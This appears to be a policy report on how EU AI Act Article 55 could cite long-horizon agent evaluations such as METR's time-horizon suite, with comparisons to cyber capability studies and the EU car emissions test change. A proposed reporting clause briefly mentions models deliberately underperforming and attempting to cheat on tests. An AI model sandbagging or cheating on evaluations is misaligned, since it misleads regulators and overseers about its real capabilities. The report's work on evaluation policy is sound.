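Several groups have applied METR's method to tasks outside its suite, all in cybersecurity. AISI used its own suite, timing experts on more than a third of the tasks and relying on expert estimates for the rest. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Sean Peters, working alone, made the earliest attempt, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*. He used five existing benchmarks and estimated all the human times without measuring any.

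| Measurement | Doubling time | Example of a horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | about 5 months over five years | 6 minutes at 50%, best models |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months since late 2024 | 16 minutes at 80%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 5.7 months since 2024 | about 3 hours at 50%, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| METR's software tasks | 4.2 months since late 2024, at 80% | about 12 hours at 50%, Claude Opus 4.6 |

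The doubling times agree fairly well, considering how different the tasks are. For comparison with its own estimate, AISI calculated METR's figure of 4.2 months from METR's published results. AISI's estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left out any single model, a range that includes METR's figure. However, AISI's previous estimate, from November 2025, was eight months. The estimate changed far more in three months than it now differs from METR's, so some of the agreement may be luck. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than AISI's trend predicted.

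The horizons themselves agree less well. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of three hours in Lyptus's study and 12 hours in METR's, and three hours is below METR's 95% confidence interval. This doesn't show that either estimate is wrong, because METR's interval accounts for a different sample of similar tasks but not for a different field. Lyptus also allowed only two million tokens per task.

The difference between two cybersecurity studies is more troubling, because they used the same basic method. The best models Peters tested had a horizon of 6 minutes and came out around April 2025, ten months before Opus 4.6. At one doubling every five months, that horizon should have grown to about 25 minutes by Opus 4.6's release, but Lyptus measured about three hours, roughly seven times as much. In *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters acknowledged that the first study had clear limitations, including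 single-shot tests. A regulator who had set a one-hour limit based on the first study would have badly misjudged what it meant in the second.

Results are likely to differ widely when each group picks its own tasks. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the first estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about eight or 20. A laboratory that uses entirely different tasks has no realistic chance of matching METR's number, however carefully it works.

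*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a different kind of test, in which six models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of them lead its capabilities index. This is useful evidence about real work, but it neither confirms nor contradicts a figure in hours.

The independent studies therefore support the general method and, roughly, the rate of growth. But nobody has yet shown that two laboratories would get the same horizon for the same model from the same long tasks, as they should with a standardised protocol.

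### What official bodies have written

A common written procedure is emerging for simpler tests. The Network defines an evaluation protocol as the operational procedures for a test, from choosing the items to scoring the answers. It tells testers to number each version of the protocol and to record the model's version, the company serving it, the exact code and all settings. But the guidance covers only automated tests of models and explicitly excludes agentic evaluations, including long-horizon tasks. The Network says many of its practices also apply to agents, but agents raise further questions about reliability, scaffolds and the isolated environments they work in.

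It advises that scoring should always be the same for all models, but that prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. This advice would help to interpret Article 55. A long-horizon protocol that followed it could fix the tasks and scoring rules but leave elicitation partly to the tester.

Other advice is harder to transfer. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the test items to adjust the set-up and keeping 20–30% for the final result. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so this split would leave only six to nine of them for the final result. METR instead adjusts its scaffold on a small separate set, but the example shows that guidance for question sets with thousands of short items may not suit long tasks.

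The broadest official text on agents is NIST AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models and agent systems. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST concedes that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Comments on the draft closed in March, and the Network was still citing the first draft in July. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) urged NIST to address evaluation for certification, which is closer to what a legal standard would need.

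NIST's other publications do not fill the gap:

- AI 800-3 is about statistics, and NIST illustrates it with 22 models on three question-and-answer benchmarks.
- AI 200-2, a draft from August, helps organisations to design their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests", as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) puts it. That could improve individual tests while making them harder to compare.
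- SP 2400-801, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns uplift, or how much AI improves what people can do. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. Comments are open until 22 February.

METR staff have contributed to two non-governmental standards, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators. STREAM sets out what companies should report about their evaluations, but at that time it focused on chemical and biological weapons. Neither standard is a procedure for running an agent on a long task.

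Formal standards seem further off. NIST has been preparing a general framework for AI testing, and said when it released an outline in 2025 that the framework is meant to fit with current and future standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC. For agent tests, the Network refers readers to NIST's draft, an example protocol by METR and two research papers. It lists no ISO or European standard, which suggests that there was no established one to cite in July 2026. The European Commission's standardisation request concerns high-risk systems, so it is unlikely to produce a standard for general-purpose models.

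The AI Office has some practical experience of testing agents. In July 2025, members of the Network published *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2025), on agents that might leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). AISI describes the aim as working towards common best practices, so the exercise helped prepare for a shared procedure. The Office's main written guide is still the Code, which sets conditions for a good evaluation but doesn't give steps for carrying one out.

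Agreement takes time even on the easier tests. The Network's members reached a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations in San Diego in December 2025, according to NIST (2026), and completed their guidance in Seoul the following July. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that they were still discussing open questions about agents at the Seoul meeting. During those seven months, METR replaced its task suite, corrected its statistics and declared its highest measurements unreliable.

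## How could a legal text refer to a method that keeps changing?

A law usually stays in force for years, but METR replaced its task suite twice in 2026. Drafters of a rule on long-horizon evaluations therefore have to decide whether the rule should change with the method. They can write it in four ways.

| Technique | Who decides what counts | What a provider can rely on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
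| Name a dated version of a test | The legislator, once | The same test every year | The test goes out of date, or nobody can run it any more |
| Refer to the version in force | Whoever maintains the test | The version that applies on the day | An outside group can change a legal duty, even by mistake |
| State a purpose and leave the method open | The provider first, then the regulator and the courts | Very little, until there is guidance or a decision | Providers pick a lenient method |
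| Require a reasoned choice of method, with disclosure | The provider, subject to the regulator's objections | A known list of things to report | Nobody has time to check the reports |

### A clause with a number in it

Suppose a law used the first technique, in these words: "The duties in this Article apply to a model once its 50% time horizon, measured under Time Horizon 1.1, exceeds 16 hours." The clause looks precise because it fixes a unit, a version and a limit.

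Cotra gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Under a 16-hour limit, the duties don't apply to this model if the best estimate counts or if the whole interval has to lie above the limit, but they do apply if only the upper end has to exceed it. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview also includes 16 hours, so whether the duties apply to that model depends on how the limit is read.

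A legislator could settle this by choosing one reading, and the choice would affect how well providers test. If the lower end of the interval counts, a provider benefits from testing on fewer tasks, because that widens the interval and brings the lower end down. If the upper end counts, the provider has to run enough tasks to show that its model is below the limit. This second reading would cover some models that are actually below the limit, but it gives clear answers. On METR's January figures, the upper end was 8 hours for GPT-5 and just over 12 for Claude Opus 4.5, so both would have been exempt, while Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would have been covered.

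No reading of the text helps with where the limit is set, though. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, so it would not vouch for any best estimate high enough to trigger the duties. A provider with a result of 18 hours could cite METR's web page to challenge the regulator.

A lower limit would avoid that, but the measurements would still be uncertain. In January the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes, a factor of 4.3. At the growth rate METR measured on the same suite, leading models take about nine months to improve by that factor. So wherever the limit is set, it would fall within the best models' intervals for roughly nine months, and during that time it would be unclear whether they had crossed it.

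Citing a version causes a different problem, because "Time Horizon 1.1" identifies a set of tasks but not the program that fits the curve. METR published a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 on 20 February and cut it to 12 on 3 March, after correcting its statistics. If the legal limit had been 13 hours, the model would have come under the duties for 11 days. If the law had also fixed the program, the incorrect figure would have remained legally correct until parliament amended the text. Since November, a provider that needed a result under version 1.1 would have to get the tasks, most of which are secret, from an organisation that has moved to a newer suite.

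It is still reasonable to ask more of a provider once its agent can complete long tasks alone, as the clause intends. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has proposed a similar "dual-trigger" framework, which combines capability triggers with safety benchmarks and does not put every model through the most rigorous and costly tests. The clause fails first because its threshold is at the edge of what the suite can measure and has no rule for uncertainty, and later because of the version of the suite it specifies.

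### When the EU changed its car test

The EU has already had to replace a test that legal limits depended on. Car makers must keep the average CO₂ emissions of their new cars below a target, and the targets were based on a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). In September 2017 the EU began replacing it with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), because it expected the new test to reflect real driving better. The same car gets a different figure under each test, so the change could have made the targets stricter or looser without a vote.

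The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/1153* (2017) dealt with this by converting new results into old ones. The EU kept checking compliance using NEDC figures until the end of 2020, although more and more cars took only the WLTP test. The Commission supplied a program called the correlation tool, which simulated the NEDC result from WLTP data. If the tool could not handle an unusual technology, the manufacturer could run the NEDC test physically. From 2021 the EU used WLTP figures to check compliance. EU law required the targets to remain comparably strict throughout.

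The Commission also expected manufacturers to try to get low figures, so it provided for random physical tests. If these showed that a declared value was more than 4% too low, or that someone had entered wrong data, a correction factor raised the manufacturer's average. These rules were hard to draft even for a mature technology. Four days after adopting the regulation, the Commission amended it to clarify the procedure (*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/1231*, 2017).

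The comparison with AI does not extend to converting results between tests. Both car tests measure the same physical process, so a program can calculate one result from the other using the car's weight, engine and resistance. Nobody has an equivalent model of an AI agent, so no formula could have predicted how METR's change of tasks would shift each horizon.

A regulator could run the same models on both suites and set a new limit about as strict as the old one, which may make it unnecessary to convert each result. Suppose the limit had been two hours under version 1.0. Of the seven models for which METR printed both figures, only GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 would have exceeded it. Under version 1.1 the seven models kept their order, but o3 rose from 94 minutes to 121, so it would have exceeded an unchanged limit by one minute although the model itself had not changed. With any new limit from 121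 minutes to just under 214, only the same two models as before would have exceeded it.

This method works only if someone can still run old models that scored near the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of just over two hours under version 1.0, but METR's comparison has no figure for it on the new suite, so the regulator would have had to retest it there. Some older models are no longer publicly available, which makes them harder to retest than old cars.

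The pace is also very different. The EU took 40 months to move from the first WLTP tests to WLTP-based compliance. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about 2,000-fold in another 40 months.

### The version in force

A reference to "METR's current method" would never be out of date, but it would let an American nonprofit change European legal duties whenever it revised its method. Since its *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the Court of Justice has not allowed EU institutions to delegate wide discretionary powers to outside bodies.

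Another obstacle is that AI providers cannot read METR's private tasks. In 2022 the Court considered EU limits on tar and nicotine in cigarette smoke, which manufacturers measure under ISO standards that the EU had not published in its Official Journal. The Court allowed the law to refer to these standards, but held that unpublished standards could bind only companies with access to the official text.

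Both objections are weaker if a public body maintains the test and publishes rules for changing it. The correlation tool for cars worked this way. The Commission released any necessary update on 1 September each year, and manufacturers could get permission to use the old version for up to two more months. If the tool malfunctioned seriously, the Commission had to replace it as soon as possible. Earlier results stayed valid in both cases, and each report had to state which version had produced it. A new version that required a change in the regulation itself could not be released until the regulation was amended.

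These rules fit METR's revisions fairly well. The March correction resembles a malfunction, which a maintainer should fix at once. The January change of tasks slightly altered what the test measured, so a legal limit tied to the test would have needed an amendment first.

EU law on industrial pollution uses the same technique on a larger scale. Under Directive 2010/75/EU on industrial emissions, the Commission organises an exchange of data between member states, industry and environmental groups on the best available techniques for each sector. A bureau of the Joint Research Centre in Seville turns the results into a reference document. After member states vote, the Commission adopts the document's conclusions as a binding decision. Authorities must set emission limits in line with these conclusions, except where the cost would be disproportionate. They have four years to bring existing plants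 into line. Under the directive's recitals, the Commission should aim to update each reference document within eight years.

Plant operators can therefore see a change coming long before it affects them, and no single company or laboratory controls the change. Operators may also choose other techniques if their emissions stay within the required range.

Eight years is far too long for agent evaluations. METR released version 1.1 on 29 January 2026 and published its warning about the suite's upper limit on 8 May, just over three months later. The industrial documents are also based on measurements from many plants, taken with instruments that everyone accepts. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, much of their data is confidential, and nobody has an instrument for measuring how dangerous a model is. The conclusions on industry can also set acceptable levels of pollution,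 whereas Article 55 sets no acceptable level of risk.

The division of labour could still carry over. The law would name a type of document and a procedure, and a public body would keep the document current with help from industry and its critics. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a policy memo written with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, supports this approach. It treats the state of the art as the product of a process involving a broad group of experts, and notes that neither the AI Act nor the Code settles who must be involved or how to decide between competing claims. For long-horizon tests, basing revisions on the condition of the test suite would be better than following a fixed schedule. The document could require a review as soon as the interval for any leading model extends beyond the longest tasks that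 the suite measures reliably.

### Leaving the method open

Article 55 mostly uses the third technique. It states a purpose, to identify and reduce systemic risks, and requires the method to be standardised and to reflect the state of the art, but it doesn't name a method. This is normal in EU product law. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains that such laws set only "essential requirements" and leave the detail to technical standards. The approach has worked in many traditional sectors, but according to the same paper it is likely to be harder for AI. Even the planned European standard on accuracy and robustness, which concerns high-risk systems, is unlikely in the paper's view to resolve the value judgements in evaluating a model.

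If a provider and the Commission disagree about a method, a court will probably not decide afresh which of them is right. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) cites a line of judgments that give the Commission a "power of appraisal" in complex technical matters. In the earliest, from 1991, the Technical University of Munich wanted to import an electron microscope free of duty, but the Commission had decided that European makers offered an equivalent. The Court accepted that the Commission had room for judgement but still annulled the decision, partly because nothing showed that the Commission's experts knew the scientific fields in which the university would use the microscope. A provider would therefore have a better chance of succeeding if it challenged the AI Office's competence or reasoning than if it tried to persuade judges that its own test was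 superior.

Critics of open wording think it gives providers too much freedom. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), the Act requires evaluation without giving it a stable technical meaning, which leaves providers to define it while the practice is still contested. CSET notes that commercial interests can easily get in the way of caution when companies set their own acceptable level of risk. It also cites a finding that fewer than half of the firms in one review reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. A provider could also get a shorter horizon by stopping a test early, since a larger budget lengthened leading models' horizons sevenfold in AISI's cybersecurity tests.

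Defenders can answer that providers are still constrained when the law leaves the method open. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, a provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Signatories of the Code must define their risk tiers in advance, so they cannot relax them after seeing a bad result. An official test can also be lenient, and every company may then use it with the law's protection. The NEDC, for example, was the official car test for years before the EU replaced it with one that it expected to reflect real driving better.

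This reply is more convincing about the law than about practice. The Commission can object to a small budget only if it knows what the budget was, and it has few staff to check. The public will rarely notice a small budget either. CSET points out that signatories must publish summaries of their reports only if a model could pose more risk than those already on the EU market, and then only as much as is needed to assess or reduce the risk. Open wording therefore needs strong rules on disclosure to the regulator.

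### A clause about reporting

The Code already requires signatories to report how they ran and scored their evaluations and to justify their choice of method on request. A clause for long-horizon tests could go further by fixing the contents of the report and the consequences of a weak result:

1. A provider whose model can act as an agent shall test it on long tasks relevant to the systemic risks it has identified, and shall explain why it preferred its method to others in use.
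2. The provider shall report to the AI Office:
   - **tasks:** the suite, its version, the number of tasks in each range of length, and the result without any public tasks;
   - **scaffold:** each scaffold and its version;
   - **budget:** the limits on tokens and time, and whether the score was still rising when the test ended;
   - **baselines:** how many human times come from measurements and how many from estimates;
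   - **interval:** the confidence interval, and which sources of error it leaves out;
   - **suite ceiling:** the task length above which the suite cannot give a reliable result;
   - **signs of under-elicitation:** refusals, technical failures, suspected deliberate underperformance, and the result under each reasonable way of counting attempts to cheat.
3. If any part of the interval lies above the ceiling, or the score was still rising at the end, the provider shall treat the result as a lower bound and shall not use it as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

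Anthropic could have used METR's measurement in its report on Opus 4.6 under this clause. It would have listed the 228 tasks, 34 of them public, and given both the official time horizon of 12 hours and the roughly seven hours that METR (2026) found without the public tasks. It would also have stated that people had completed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The result is a lower bound because the interval extends to 66 hours, beyond the measurement's ceiling of 16 hours. Anthropic would therefore have needed other evidence to prove that the model was too weak to be dangerous.

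For Mythos Preview, the suite, the ceiling and the consequence are the same, so nobody has to decide whether its horizon is 15 hours or 20. GPT-5's interval on version 1.1, by contrast, runs from just under two hours to eight, entirely below the ceiling. If its score had also stopped rising, OpenAI could have used the result as evidence of a limit. The clause therefore separates models by whether the test was hard enough for them.

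The clause has weaknesses. METR announced the 16-hour ceiling almost three months after it first published a figure for Opus 4.6, so a provider in February would have had to work out the ceiling itself and might have set it too high. The AI Office could reduce this problem by requiring a minimum number of tasks above any claimed horizon. The clause also doesn't determine when extra precautions begin, which still depends on the provider's risk tiers and the Commission's view of them.

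Reporting everything on the list should be feasible. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's rules on elicitation with the practice of eight AI companies. Some disclosures about budgets, such as flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests, already existed a year ago. The harder problem is that a provider can nearly always produce reasons, and a well-written justification for a poor test takes the regulator a long time to refute.

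As a remedy, the AI Office could adapt the random checks on cars. It could pick a few tasks from a provider's report and rerun them with a larger budget or another scaffold. A 4% tolerance on the horizon would be far too strict because the intervals are so wide. Comparing success rates on the same tasks would be a much more sensitive check, and the Office could treat a clear improvement as a sign of poor elicitation in the rest of the report. This would give providers some reason to try hard in their original evaluations.

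### Certainty about what?

The case for a fixed test is that a company facing heavy fines should know in advance what the law requires. This is a serious argument, but "what the law requires" covers several different things a provider may want to know.

One question is whether the duties apply at all. A fixed number is useful here, and the AI Act already has one. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold will also become outdated, but a time horizon would be a poor substitute. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training ends, without a task suite or a human baseline, and the result does not depend on how hard anyone tried to elicit the model's abilities.

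Another question is whether a test that was good enough last year still counts. Lawmakers can easily ensure that it does, as they did for car makers, by keeping old results valid for the decisions that relied on them. But a model still on the market may need a new test, because better scaffolds can make it more capable.

Certainty about how to test does more harm than other kinds of certainty, because it requires a fixed method. The harm depends on which part of the method is fixed. If the tasks are fixed, new models soon pass nearly all of them. A trigger based on those tasks then catches almost every new model, which wastes effort but lets few dangerous ones through. Fixing the token budget or scaffold is worse, because it makes new models look weaker than they are, and the provider can use the law as an excuse. A legislator who wants some stability should therefore fix the tasks for a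 while and leave the elicitation open.

The better compromise combines several of the techniques. The law would state the purpose, and the AI Office would keep a list of dated protocols that providers could safely use. Providers could depart from the list if they gave reasons, but all of them would have to file the same report. Companies might then do only what the list requires, so each protocol would need an expiry rule. If expiry were tied to the suite's ceiling, version 1.1 would have stopped counting as evidence of a leading model's limits by May 2026, though regulators could still have used it to compare older models.
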